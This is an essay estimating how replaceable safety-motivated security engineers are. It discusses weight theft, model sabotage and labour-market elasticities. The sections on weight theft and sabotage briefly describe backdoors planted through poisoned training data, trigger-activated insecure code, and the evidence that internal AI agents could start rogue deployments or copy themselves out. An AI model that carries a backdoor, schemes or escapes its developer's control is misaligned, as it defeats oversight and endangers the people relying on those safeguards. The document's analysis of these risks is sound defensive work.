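# How Replaceable Are Safety-Motivated Security Engineers?

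## Two kinds of security work and the idea of replaceability

Computer security is the work of protecting information systems against unauthorized use. Safety-motivated security engineers choose this work mainly to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), not mainly for pay or interest. Many of them are offered well-paid commercial jobs. Whether taking such a job does much good depends partly on their replaceability, which is the degree to which someone else would have produced the same results if they had not taken the job. The job's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes it and what happens if they do not.

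### What commercial security engineers do

Application security, or AppSec, means finding, fixing and preventing flaws in the software an organization writes or runs. A common flaw is code that looks up a record without checking who is asking for it. For example, a bank customer might view a statement at a web address that ends in their account number, then change one digit and see a stranger's statement. An AppSec engineer finds the flaw by reading the code or sending the same request from two test accounts, then adds a permission check to every such request and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. In *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies warned that no simple library or security function removes this kind of flaw, since every use is different. They cited a 2019 breach at a US financial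 firm that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

Red-teaming means carrying out authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Penetration testing is a narrower, time-limited form of it. CISA runs a red team, and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two of its exercises. At a government-services organization, the team found a web application that still had its default password, sent phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. The detection software raised alerts, but the defenders did not respond effectively. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they learned of the breach only when CISA told them afterwards. At a water utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and staff cut off each infected machine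 within 20 minutes. The testers then asked for a foothold inside the network to continue the exercise, and from there they took full control at the utility too. At both organizations they succeeded through bad configuration, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, and they reported no previously unknown software flaws.

### Weight theft, sabotage and rogue deployment

Catastrophic-risk security is aimed at different dangers: theft of model weights by states, sabotage of AI development, and rogue deployment.

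Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led a study of the problem at the research organization RAND, explained why this is worse than ordinary theft of trade secrets. A developer can monitor how customers use its model and block dangerous requests, but it can't do so when a thief runs the model on separate machines, and the thief can also train away the refusals the developer built in. The thief also avoids the cost of training. Nevo put that cost at $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of the time, and the cost of processing a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at less than half a cent once someone has the weights.

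*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo et al., 2024), lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Probably only state-level operations could use eight of these methods. An ordinary company therefore has little reason to prepare for those eight, and few commercial engineers will have practiced against them. The report also defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

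| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | – |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
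| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the few targets they care about most | 8 |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. The skills needed also change at the higher levels. SL2 adds external reviews and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and SL3 adds continuous penetration testing, so a good commercial engineer would recognize most of the work at those levels. At SL4, the security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and the ability to discover zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). At SL5, except for production use, the weights are kept on a network with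 no connection to the outside world.

RAND judged that no AI developer could reach SL5 in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, describes the adversary as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with knowledge years ahead of anything public. Companies do not publish their security levels. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed in May that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3.

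One example of this work is capping, in hardware, how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. Weights run to terabytes, and at one megabit a second a single terabyte takes about three months to get out, which leaves time to notice the theft. Even this fairly simple idea divided the experts RAND interviewed, some of whom thought such limits extremely useful while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

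An attacker can sabotage a model without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Here, "sabotage" covers both. Ordinary performance tests should catch a degraded model fairly easily. A subverted model is harder to detect because it might write insecure code only when it meets a trigger phrase or, as a future possibility in their view, scheme for the attacker with no trigger at all. Attackers may not need to break in to subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to Thiergart's talk, two rival states with equally advanced AI have little left to steal from each other, but each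 gains a great deal from setting the other back just as AI starts to automate AI research.

A rogue deployment is an AI system running without its developer's authorization or outside its safeguards. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR looked for the preconditions for one inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. METR expected their potential robustness to grow substantially within months. To a security engineer, the model is then a new kind of insider, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the defenses against it overlap heavily with those against states. For example, a cap on outgoing data slows a model trying to copy itself out as well as it slows a spy.

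Employers pay for commercial security because they lose money without it. They have much less financial reason to pay for security against catastrophic risks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not change, and that a developer that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't falls behind them. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes weight theft, model integrity and rogue deployment among the neglected problems. The shortlist leaves out AI red-teaming because it already has relatively good funding, talent and awareness. So a job with "AI" and "security" in its title may still fall outside catastrophic-risk security.

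Ordinary application security (AppSec) jobs are hard to classify when the employer is a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer*, a job advertisement with a salary of $300,000 to $405,000, lists design reviews, threat modeling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how), code-review tools and management of the bug bounty. Nearly all of that would fit a job at a bank. A more senior version from July 2026, Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2026), pays $320,000 to $485,000 and describes less ordinary work. The team secures the systems that build and serve Claude, the company's AI model. Claude does much of the routine work, including drafting fixes and sorting incoming bug reports, while people supply the judgment. Some of the projects, such as sandboxes that confine what an AI agent can touch and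 rules for which credentials it may hold, use the techniques that would contain a rogue deployment. Others protect customers of a commercial product. Chaver calls security work at a frontier developer the most direct route to the neglected problems. That seems right for the employer as a whole, but any one hire may spend the week on other work, so it is safer to classify such a job by its tasks.

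### Being replaced and mattering

The usual example of replaceability is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon appears to have saved 100 lives. But if this surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and would have saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's true impact is smaller. Career advisers at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours made this argument well known among people who choose careers for their social impact. In its early days, the organization sometimes went further and suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero.

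Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, took that back in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. The argument shows that true impact is below apparent impact. It does not show how far below. If the surgeon's true impact is half the apparent one, that is still 50 lives, and nobody should ignore 50 lives. Todd gave three reasons why the discount might be modest:

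- The post may stay empty. The employer may find nobody else at the salary on offer, in which case the person is not replaceable at all.
- The next candidate may be worse. Employers try to pick their best applicant, and many of them say that good ones are hard to find.
- The displaced candidate, the person who would have had the job otherwise, does something else. If that is useful work at another organization, it belongs in the sum too.

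These carry over to security with little change. A software firm that loses its preferred AppSec engineer may leave the job open for months, or hire someone who misses the flaw in the statement page. If she accepts, the candidate she displaces probably takes an AppSec job elsewhere and may displace another person there, and so on. Todd did not quantify these effects. He called the typical importance of replaceability highly uncertain and recommended researching the particular situation, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. He also apologized because he feared that the cruder version had put people off jobs at high-impact organizations. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, define replaceability by comparison with the next most likely candidate, which is too narrow for a job that might go unfilled.

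Todd's first reason suggests that a safety-motivated engineer with a commercial offer would be harder to replace in that job. In a tight labor market, employers have trouble filling jobs at the pay they offer, so a post she turns down is more likely to stay empty. But high pay also leads programmers to retrain, students to switch courses and consultants to take permanent jobs, and over a few years some of them fill posts like the one she turned down. An empty post may also matter little for her purposes. If nobody fixes the bank's statement page, customers can suffer real harm, but the chance that a state steals a frontier model's weights hardly changes.

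There are exceptions. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence tampered with a single software supplier's updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this put backdoors into 18,000 organizations, and that the attackers went on to exploit more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. An AppSec engineer at a company whose software runs inside an AI developer therefore contributes something to weight security, though one at a retailer mostly doesn't.

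"Would someone else do it?" and "How much does it matter if nobody does?" are separate questions, and a great deal of confusion comes from answering only the one about replacement. Leaving aside differences in skill, a rough formula joins them:

counterfactual impact ≈ (chance that the work goes undone without this person) × (value of the work)

In an invented example, a retailer's AppSec post has a 60% chance of staying empty if she declines it, and a weight-security post at an AI developer has a 20% chance. On replaceability alone, the retailer's job looks three times better. But if a year of the weight-security work does 50 times as much to reduce catastrophic risk, the retailer's job scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the developer's scores 0.2 × 50 = 10. The developer's job now ranks higher, and only a very large error in the 20% would change that. However, this result depends mostly on the 50,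 which is much harder to measure than a vacancy rate.

The estimate for a real person starts with the added-job share, which is the expected number of extra filled jobs in a field, between 0 and 1, when one more person enters it. This share depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. The next steps are to check whether the market for the particular role is tight and to adjust for how much better or worse the next candidate would be. For catastrophic-risk security, the estimate also requires counting the people already working on it and finding out why its posts stay hard to fill. The last step is to weight each result by how much the work reduces catastrophic risk, and to credit the commercial job with any chance it gives of moving into the scarcer work later.

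## Estimating how many extra engineers one entrant adds

When a safety-motivated engineer takes a security job, the number of filled security jobs usually rises, but by less than one, because her arrival changes what other people do. The added-job share measures this rise and can serve as the first factor in the formula above, the chance that the work goes undone without her. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) shows how to calculate the share from textbook supply and demand.

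### From one entrant to a fraction of a job

Suppose 10,000 people with similar skills work in a field at about $150,000 a year, and many employers compete for them. If one more person becomes willing to work there, employers have slightly more people to choose from, so pay falls slightly. At the lower pay, a few people who were barely willing to work for the old salary leave or never join, and a few employers who couldn't quite justify another engineer now hire one. Pay stops falling when the number of extra jobs matches the number of extra workers who remain.

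Elasticity measures how strong these reactions are. Write e_s for the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of willing workers changes when pay changes by 1%, and e_d for the elasticity of demand, the same thing for the number of jobs on offer. (Demand elasticities are strictly negative, since employers want fewer people when pay rises, but the sign doesn't matter here.) If N people work in the field and pay falls by a fraction p, then e_s × N × p workers leave and employers create e_d × N × p jobs. The entrant brings one extra worker, so at the new balance

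e_d × N × p = 1 − e_s × N × p

and therefore N × p = 1 / (e_s + e_d). Multiplying by e_d gives the number of jobs created:

added-job share = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

N has dropped out. A bigger field has a smaller pay cut spread over more people, and the two cancel. For the field of 10,000, three pairs of elasticities work out like this:

| e_s | e_d | Fall in a $150,000 salary | Workers who leave | Added-job share |
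|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $7.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | $6.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $6.00 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If labor supply and demand are equally elastic, the entrant adds half a job. If workers can easily go elsewhere and employers barely change their hiring when pay changes, most of the adjustment comes from other people leaving, and she adds a fifth of a job. If workers tend to stay and employers hire many more people when pay falls, she adds four-fifths of a job.

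The share depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. In a comment on Ben Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd put it at 0.2 to 0.8 in ordinary job markets. He gave no calculation, but the formula gives this range as long as neither side of the market is more than four times as responsive as the other. The range is a guess about how much the two sides differ in responsiveness, and Todd said the precise figure depends on the market.

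O'Keeffe-O'Donovan treats the share as an expected value. Firms don't revise their hiring plans over a $7.50 change in salary, so most entrants change nothing. But occasionally one arrives when a firm is close to opening another post, and causes it to do so. If 1,000 entrants would add about 500 jobs, even in uneven batches, an entrant who can't tell whether her entry will matter should count it as adding half a job.

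### Which market a security job resembles

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan then sorted fields by how well they fit the simple model. Some have a fixed number of posts. The UK trains a roughly fixed number of doctors and barristers each year, so one more applicant to medical school affects who gets in but not how many do, and the share is close to zero. A minimum wage above the market rate has the same effect, because pay can't fall and employers have no reason to hire more. No license caps the number of penetration testers, but a consultancy that takes eight trainees every autumn and turns away forty also has a fixed number of places, at least until management changes it. This is the main concern for a junior tester, and whether it applies depends on how many qualified people are currently applying.

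A ceiling on pay raises the number of engineers that one entrant adds. US government agencies pay by fixed bands, and Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) concluded in *Hackers Wanted*, a study for RAND, that these bands limit pay most for the best security staff. Suppose an agency has ten posts and only six suitable people who will accept the capped salary. A seventh adds one full engineer, because the agency can't raise its offer to attract someone else.

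In fields with transferable skills, such as banking and consultancy, workers leave easily when pay falls, so O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected a share below one half. A junior tester whose firm does not have fixed posts belongs in this group, since someone who can script, read network traffic and administer a cloud account can also do several other computing jobs. The share also depends heavily on how narrowly one defines the field, because a narrower field has more alternatives just outside it and so a more elastic supply. At the extreme, a single bank competing with many identical banks could lose all its AppSec engineers by paying slightly less than the others, and one more applicant to that bank would add next to nothing to its staff. The entrant should draw the boundary around the work whose results she cares about. If she cares about weight security at any frontier developer, she should count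 a colleague who moves from one developer to another as still in the field.

Qualified doctors are a better comparison for senior AppSec engineers, because the cap on medical school places no longer affects them. Demand for doctors is inelastic because hospitals can't easily substitute anything else for them. Supply is inelastic too, because people who have trained for a decade don't leave over a small pay cut. Since the two elasticities are roughly equal, the share is about 0.5, close to an estimate of 0.6 for doctors that O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought very reasonable. Senior AppSec engineers also have years of training that employers can't get any other way. But they can return to ordinary software engineering far more easily than doctors can leave medicine, which suggests a share somewhat below 0.5.

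Charity workers are different because many of them want that particular work. They will accept a small pay cut, so supply is inelastic and one entrant adds perhaps 0.5 to 1 extra worker. The same may apply to a weight-security specialist if she and her colleagues are there for the mission. Her skills are also rare, and highly specialized jobs are another of O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's cases. The charity evaluator GiveWell had said it struggled to find people who met its criteria. Someone who joins an organization like that probably raises its staff by close to one, and supply and demand curves are a poor guide to what happens. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought such cases rare in junior posts and more plausible as a career advances. Few employers need weight-security specialists, which also raises the estimate slightly, because an employer with market power must consider that a higher offer to one recruit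 may raise pay for everyone.

### Does threshold hiring add a whole job?

Kuhn argued for a share of 1 much more broadly. He said that many firms practice threshold hiring, meaning they take everyone who clears a quality bar instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. If it hires one more person, it turns nobody else away. This makes e_d infinite in the formula, so the share goes to 1 however supply responds.

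Kuhn conceded that a firm in this position should arguably spend more on recruitment until another hire is no longer worth the cost. He replied that technical talent might be so scarce that higher pay would bring in no one new, that firms with high profit margins can stay somewhat irrational for a long time, and that a person choosing a job should go by what firms do, sensible or not. His evidence was his own experience in software and finance, which he called highly anecdotal.

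Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments how the bar got where it is. A firm wants to hire anyone who will earn it more than they cost. How much a new trader can earn depends on how many traders the whole industry already has, and hardly at all on how many work at that one firm. So the firm has a bar and no quota, as Kuhn described, but supply and demand across the industry set that bar, which rises gradually as people enter the industry and falls as they leave.

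Suppose fifty software firms each hire any AppSec engineer who scores at least 80 on a practical test. A new engineer scores 90 and gets a job, and nobody loses an offer that week. Over the following year, though, the firms have slightly fewer unfixed flaws for the next engineer to work on, and one firm raises its minimum score to 81. An engineer who scored 80 is then rejected when she would otherwise have been hired. No recruiter could connect her rejection to the earlier hire, so people who do the hiring can report in good faith that they never turn away a good candidate.

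Christiano's reply seems right about large fields, and it has some support from outside finance. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) studied the internet boom of the 1990s, when firms complained loudly of shortages, and concluded from the rise in computer scientists' pay that demand for them was far from perfectly elastic.

The reply is weaker when a field is so small and so short of people that one more hire barely reduces the work left to do. If a developer needs thirty people for weight security and has found nine, hiring a tenth won't make it noticeably pickier about the eleventh. Its hiring bar may depend mostly on trust and minimum competence, and those requirements don't rise as more people enter the field. Kuhn's figure of 1 is then a fair approximation for now, provided the developer would really hire all thirty.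 If it has the budget for only ten, the number of posts is fixed, even if it advertises more.

### Why the share shrinks over time

The supply of security staff responds slowly to rising demand. Libicki and colleagues used this to explain why pay rose sharply after 2007, when cyberattacks on Estonia and intrusions into Pentagon computers alarmed employers. Training takes years, and people in neighboring occupations who already have the right skills don't all switch at once, so at first employers mostly bid against each other for the same people. Once newly trained people arrive, staff numbers grow and pay falls part of the way back.

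University figures that RAND collected show the lag. The average North American computer science department had about 400 students at the height of the dot-com boom, 200 in 2007 and 300 in 2012, and the number of graduates rose and fell about two years later. Given time, the response can be very large. After pay for petroleum engineers jumped in the early 2000s, US universities quadrupled the number they graduated between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Kuehn and Salzman describe how this response can create cycles in engineering, in which high pay attracts many students who all graduate a few years later and push pay down.

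The security workforce has grown much as RAND expected. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) shows 45,000 full-time information security analysts in 2011 and 94,000 in 2017. These totals don't reveal the elasticity of supply, because demand was also rising and they don't show how much of the growth came from demand and how much from supply.

Because of the lag, an entrant adds more at first than later. In her first year, she may fill a post that no one else was ready to take. By her sixth, someone who would have retrained for that post if pay had been slightly higher has settled into another career. If she adds 0.8 of an engineer for two years and 0.3 for the next eight, she adds an average of 0.4 over the decade.

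Employers are also slow to adjust. Libicki and colleagues point to the cost of recruiting, vetting and training skilled staff, and to evidence that manufacturers take at least a year to adjust their workforce to a change in sales. The share depends on the ratio of the two elasticities, so a low e_s in the short run raises it only if e_d has not fallen as far. Over a few months both may be close to zero, and the formula is then of little help. In that case it is more useful to ask whether the post was already open and how long it had been vacant.

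### What the measured elasticities imply

There appear to be no published estimates of the elasticity of supply or demand for salaried security jobs. The RAND study discusses the shapes of the supply and demand curves but doesn't quantify them. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warned that estimates for single industries are scarce, and those that exist can differ widely. One study of nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one estimated it at 0.1.

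Computer scientists are the closest large group with usable figures. Bound and colleagues built a model in which students choose a major at 20 and workers can switch occupations each year at a cost that depends on their age, then fitted it to US data from 1994 to 2004. In the long run, a lasting 1% rise in pay relative to other technical jobs increased the number of Americans working as computer scientists by about 5.4%. The response after one year was much smaller. Because most foreign computer scientists came through sponsorship by a US firm, the researchers had no change in supply that was independent of what employers wanted. They therefore could not estimate demand, and assumed e_d was between 1.3 and 4.0. With these figures, the formula gives an added-job share of 0.19 to 0.43.

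Their simulations allow a rough check. If firms had been unable to employ more foreign computer scientists than in 1994, total employment in the field in 2004 would have been 3.8% to 9.0% lower, and the number of Americans in it would have been 7.0% to 13.6% higher. These percentages imply that the extra foreign recruits made up roughly 14.5% of the workforce, so each of them added between 0.26 and 0.62 of a job. The 0.62 comes from the most elastic demand they considered. This range is higher than the long-run formula gives, as expected when supply has had only ten years to adjust.

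In *Recruitment Competition and Labor Demand for High-Skilled Foreign Workers*, Raux is more doubtful that skilled newcomers displace anyone. Using data from 2010 to 2019, he found that employers seek more foreign workers when competition for labor is stiffer, especially in computing. But Bound and colleagues had already suggested how such patterns could arise despite displacement. If recruiting abroad is costly, firms do it mainly when demand is rising, so foreign and American employment can rise together even though each foreign recruit keeps American employment lower than it would have been.

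Other estimates are similar. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) puts the average elasticity of supply across occupations at 2.85, assuming that ability in one occupation is unrelated to ability in another. With the same range for demand, the share would be 0.31 to 0.58. For engineers, Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found supply and enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. Bound and colleagues report Ryoo and Rosen's figures as 1.2 to 2.2 for demand and 2.5 to 4.5 for enrollment. The enrollment figure doesn't belong in the formula because it describes the flow of new students, not the whole stock of people willing to work.

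All these figures use values of e_d that economists have assumed or estimated for other groups, mostly with data from before 2005. AI tools that draft fixes and sort bug reports have since made it easier to manage with fewer engineers when pay rises. That probably makes demand more elastic and raises the share, though the same tools may reduce what an extra engineer is worth.

The only elasticities from security concern bug bounties. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used data from the bounty platform HackerOne and found an elasticity of supply of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median. They took this to mean that money is not these freelancers' main motivation. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, examined Google's program, which raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. They found an elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs together,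 close to HackerOne's, but 7.24 for bugs in the most sensitive systems. Researchers went from finding one of those every three months to more than three a month. The 7.24 estimate rests on very few bugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.

Neither figure should go into the formula for a salaried job, because both count bugs rather than people, and many bounty hunters work part time or are students. The contrast between them is still useful. Google attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not noticeably more newcomers each month, and its existing researchers turned to more valuable targets. No other large program raised its rewards at the time, so Google could draw talent from other programs.

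People RAND interviewed placed the shortage in the top 1 to 5 percent of security staff, those who can find hidden flaws or detect a patient, skilled intruder. One large employer counted four of its 600 security staff as top tier and thought it could at most triple that number under ideal conditions. Supply at the top may therefore be very elastic for one employer with money, which can hire from others, but quite inelastic for all employers together. Weight security is somewhere in between, because the field is small enough for AI developers to fill posts by outbidding banks and defense contractors. A specialist who joins adds nearly a whole job if the developer would otherwise have left the post open at the old salary, but less than she thinks if it would have raised the salary to fill it.

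The ranges below are judgments drawn from these comparisons, not measurements. They are based on the assumption that everyone who can do a job does it equally well. This assumption matters most for senior roles.

| Role | Share in the first year or two | Share over a decade | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tester | 0–0.3 | 0–0.4 | Fixed posts if applicants queue, otherwise transferable skills |
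| Senior AppSec engineer | 0.5–0.8 | 0.2–0.5 | Qualified doctors, computer scientists |
| Weight-security specialist | 0.7–1 | 0.5–0.8 | Specialized jobs, strong preference for the work |

Which column to use depends on when the work has to be done. An engineer who wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 should give the first column the most weight, since a student who switches to security today because salaries are slightly higher will barely have graduated by then. Someone planning a twenty-year career in commercial AppSec should use the second column.

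## Checking how tight the market is for a given security role

In the first year or two, a junior tester's added-job share could be between zero and about 0.3, depending mostly on whether qualified people are already waiting for those jobs. A senior engineer's share depends on how long the employer would have kept searching if she had not taken the job. Neither share can be estimated from general claims about a cybersecurity skills shortage, because one employer can spend a year looking for a senior engineer while turning away dozens of beginners. Four measures can help test whether a particular role has a shortage: vacancies, time to fill, pay compared with similar work, and suitable applicants per post. Each can be misleading, and many published figures come from organizations that sell training or certificates.

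### Vacancies and unfunded needs

For years, the usual evidence of a shortage was an estimate of the global workforce gap from ISC2, a membership organization that certifies security professionals. The last estimate, in 2024, was 4.8 million people, nearly as many as the 5.5 million then working in the field, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals at work from the number that respondents said their organizations required to be properly secure. A manager who says they need six engineers but has money for only four therefore adds two people to the gap, even though there are no vacancies for them.

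ISC2 (2025) left the estimate out of its next study, a survey of 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers, because respondents now rank skills shortages above staff shortages. ISC2 published that study on December 4, 2025, and does not seem to have published a 2026 edition in the year since. In the 12 months before the survey, 36% of respondents had seen cuts to security budgets, 24% layoffs and 39% hiring freezes. Among organizations with at least 10,000 employees, 49% had frozen hiring. The share of respondents who thought their team had the right number of people rose from 30% to 34%.

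ISC2 also asked why teams lacked skills. Thirty percent of respondents said they couldn't find people with those skills, 29% said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but couldn't afford them. So respondents cited money at least as often as scarcity. This matters for the added-job share because one more applicant helps an employer who can't find anyone, but not one who has no funding for the post.

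ISACA (2025), a professional association that also sells certifications, reported that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled positions. "Understaffed" is an opinion, often that of the people doing the extra work. Unfilled positions are more concrete, but ordinary hiring also produces many of them. Suppose a team opens four posts a year at random times and fills each one after three months with the candidate it wanted. It has one post open on average, and at least one open on about 63% of days. If every team hired this way, without unusual trouble, the share with unfilled positions would be roughly what ISACA reported.

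ISACA repeated its survey in 2026 with about 1,800 respondents. Of these, 39% said their organization's security function was somewhat underfunded and 16% said it was significantly underfunded (Information Age, *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink*, 2026). Among European respondents, 56% said their teams were understaffed (ISACA, *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*, 2026), and more than half expected no increase in their security budget over the next year (ITPro, *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*, 2026). An understaffed team with no budget increase may not be hiring, even if it badly needs people.

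Another common statistic is the supply-demand ratio from CyberSeek, a US data project whose partners include the standards agency NIST and the certification body CompTIA. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) put the ratio at 69%, or "69 workers for every 100 job openings", and the existing workforce at 1.1 million. Those figures are consistent only if the ratio counts employed security workers as supply and their jobs as demand, so it does not mean that 100 vacancies attract 69 candidates. By June 2025, the ratio was 74% (CyberSeek, 2025), which suggests a slightly looser market than two years before.

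The sponsors' interests affect more than the headline number. ISC2, ISACA and CompTIA earn money from certificates, and the SANS Institute sells security courses, with certificates from its affiliate GIAC. A shortage of skills helps them sell these just as well as a shortage of people. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organizations said that lacking the right staff was a bigger problem than lacking enough staff. Respondents had to pick one, though 19% of them said elsewhere in the survey that their teams had no skills gap. Results that don't help the sponsor deserve more trust, such as the layoffs and freezes ISC2 reported, or SANS's finding that employers have little trouble filling the entry-level posts for which beginners buy courses.

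### Time to fill by seniority

SANS asked 947 people, most of them security leaders and 56% of them in North America, how long their organization takes on average from posting a job to hiring someone. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) breaks the answers down by experience:

| Level | Under 3 months | 6 months or more | Has not hired at this level | Called hardest to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
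| Entry (0–2 years) | 63% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Junior (2–5 years) | 43% | 20% | 7% | 6% |
| Mid-level (5–10 years) | 22% | 33% | 9% | 23% |
| Senior (10–15 years) | 14% | 55% | 11% | 22% |
| Expert (15+ years) | 13% | 52% | 23% | 27% |

The 55% is the share of respondents whose organizations take an average of six months or longer to make a senior hire. SANS's press release instead presents it as the share of senior hires that take that long. In the survey, a bank that recruits forty senior engineers a year counts the same as a firm that recruits one. Among organizations that had hired at the level in question, the share averaging six months or more is about 62% for senior staff and 68% for experts.

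In SANS's data, senior posts are more than five times as likely as entry-level ones to take at least half a year to fill. This difference is the best evidence that seniority matters more than the general state of the market. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) reports that, of more than 3,800 respondents, 38% say it takes three to six months to fill an entry-level post and 39% say the same of higher-level ones. That similarity doesn't rule out a large difference between levels, because a single bracket doesn't show how many posts take longer. SANS's shares for the same bracket are also nearly equal, at 20% for entry-level posts and 19% for senior ones.

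A long search doesn't prove that candidates are scarce. Of SANS's respondents, 31% listed their own lengthy hiring process among their main difficulties. A post can also wait for a budget decision. In Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026), Deidre Diamond, who runs the staffing firm CyberSN, says that when a chief executive or finance chief leaves, employers put open security positions on hold until the successor has set priorities. However, a firm that gives up after eight months and withdraws the post may drop out of the statistics, which makes a tight market look looser. Comparing a security post with an equally senior software post at the same employer is a useful check, because if both take seven months to fill, the employer is slow to hire in general.

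SANS did not separate the roles, so its senior row includes both a compliance specialist and an AppSec engineer with 12 years' experience. Much of the recent demand may be for the compliance specialist. SANS itself stresses this demand, reporting that the share of organizations whose hiring is affected by regulation jumped from 40% to 95% in a year. That jump is hard to believe. In one chart, 38% of respondents report no impact on hiring from any regulation, but in the next only 5% do, probably because SANS asked the second question mainly of those already affected.

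### Pay and applicants

When employers compete for too few people, they raise their offers, so in a tight market pay for the role should grow faster than pay for other work the same people could do. For an AppSec engineer, that other work is mostly software engineering. A high salary alone is weak evidence of a tight market, since it may reflect years of training or the cost of living in San Francisco.

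General evidence on pay doesn't suggest that employers are bidding against each other for staff. ISC2 lists stagnant wages among the causes of lower job satisfaction. In SANS's survey, salary was the most common hiring difficulty, at 46%, just ahead of unqualified candidates at 42%. ISACA's respondents named poor pay as a common reason for resignations, according to ITPro. An employer who offers $110,000 for work that pays $160,000 elsewhere will have trouble hiring in any market. An engineer who accepts the low offer adds nearly a whole job's worth of work, as she would at a government agency with capped pay. But she has to take a pay cut that others refuse, and this employer, unlike the agency, could fill the post quickly by offering more.

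Good current pay figures for AppSec engineers and red-teamers do not seem to exist. US occupational pay statistics have no separate category for either role. Salary websites list both, but their samples are often small and self-selected, and the same title can cover very different work. The closest solid figure is for security jobs that ask for AI skills. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the median advertised pay for these jobs was 14.9% above the median for all security postings in Lightcast's US data for October 2025 to March 2026. Part of that premium probably comes from seniority and location, because the comparison doesn't control for them. Anthropic advertised $300,000 to $405,000 for an AppSec engineer, but one very rich employer's offer is a poor guide to what a bank or a retailer pays.

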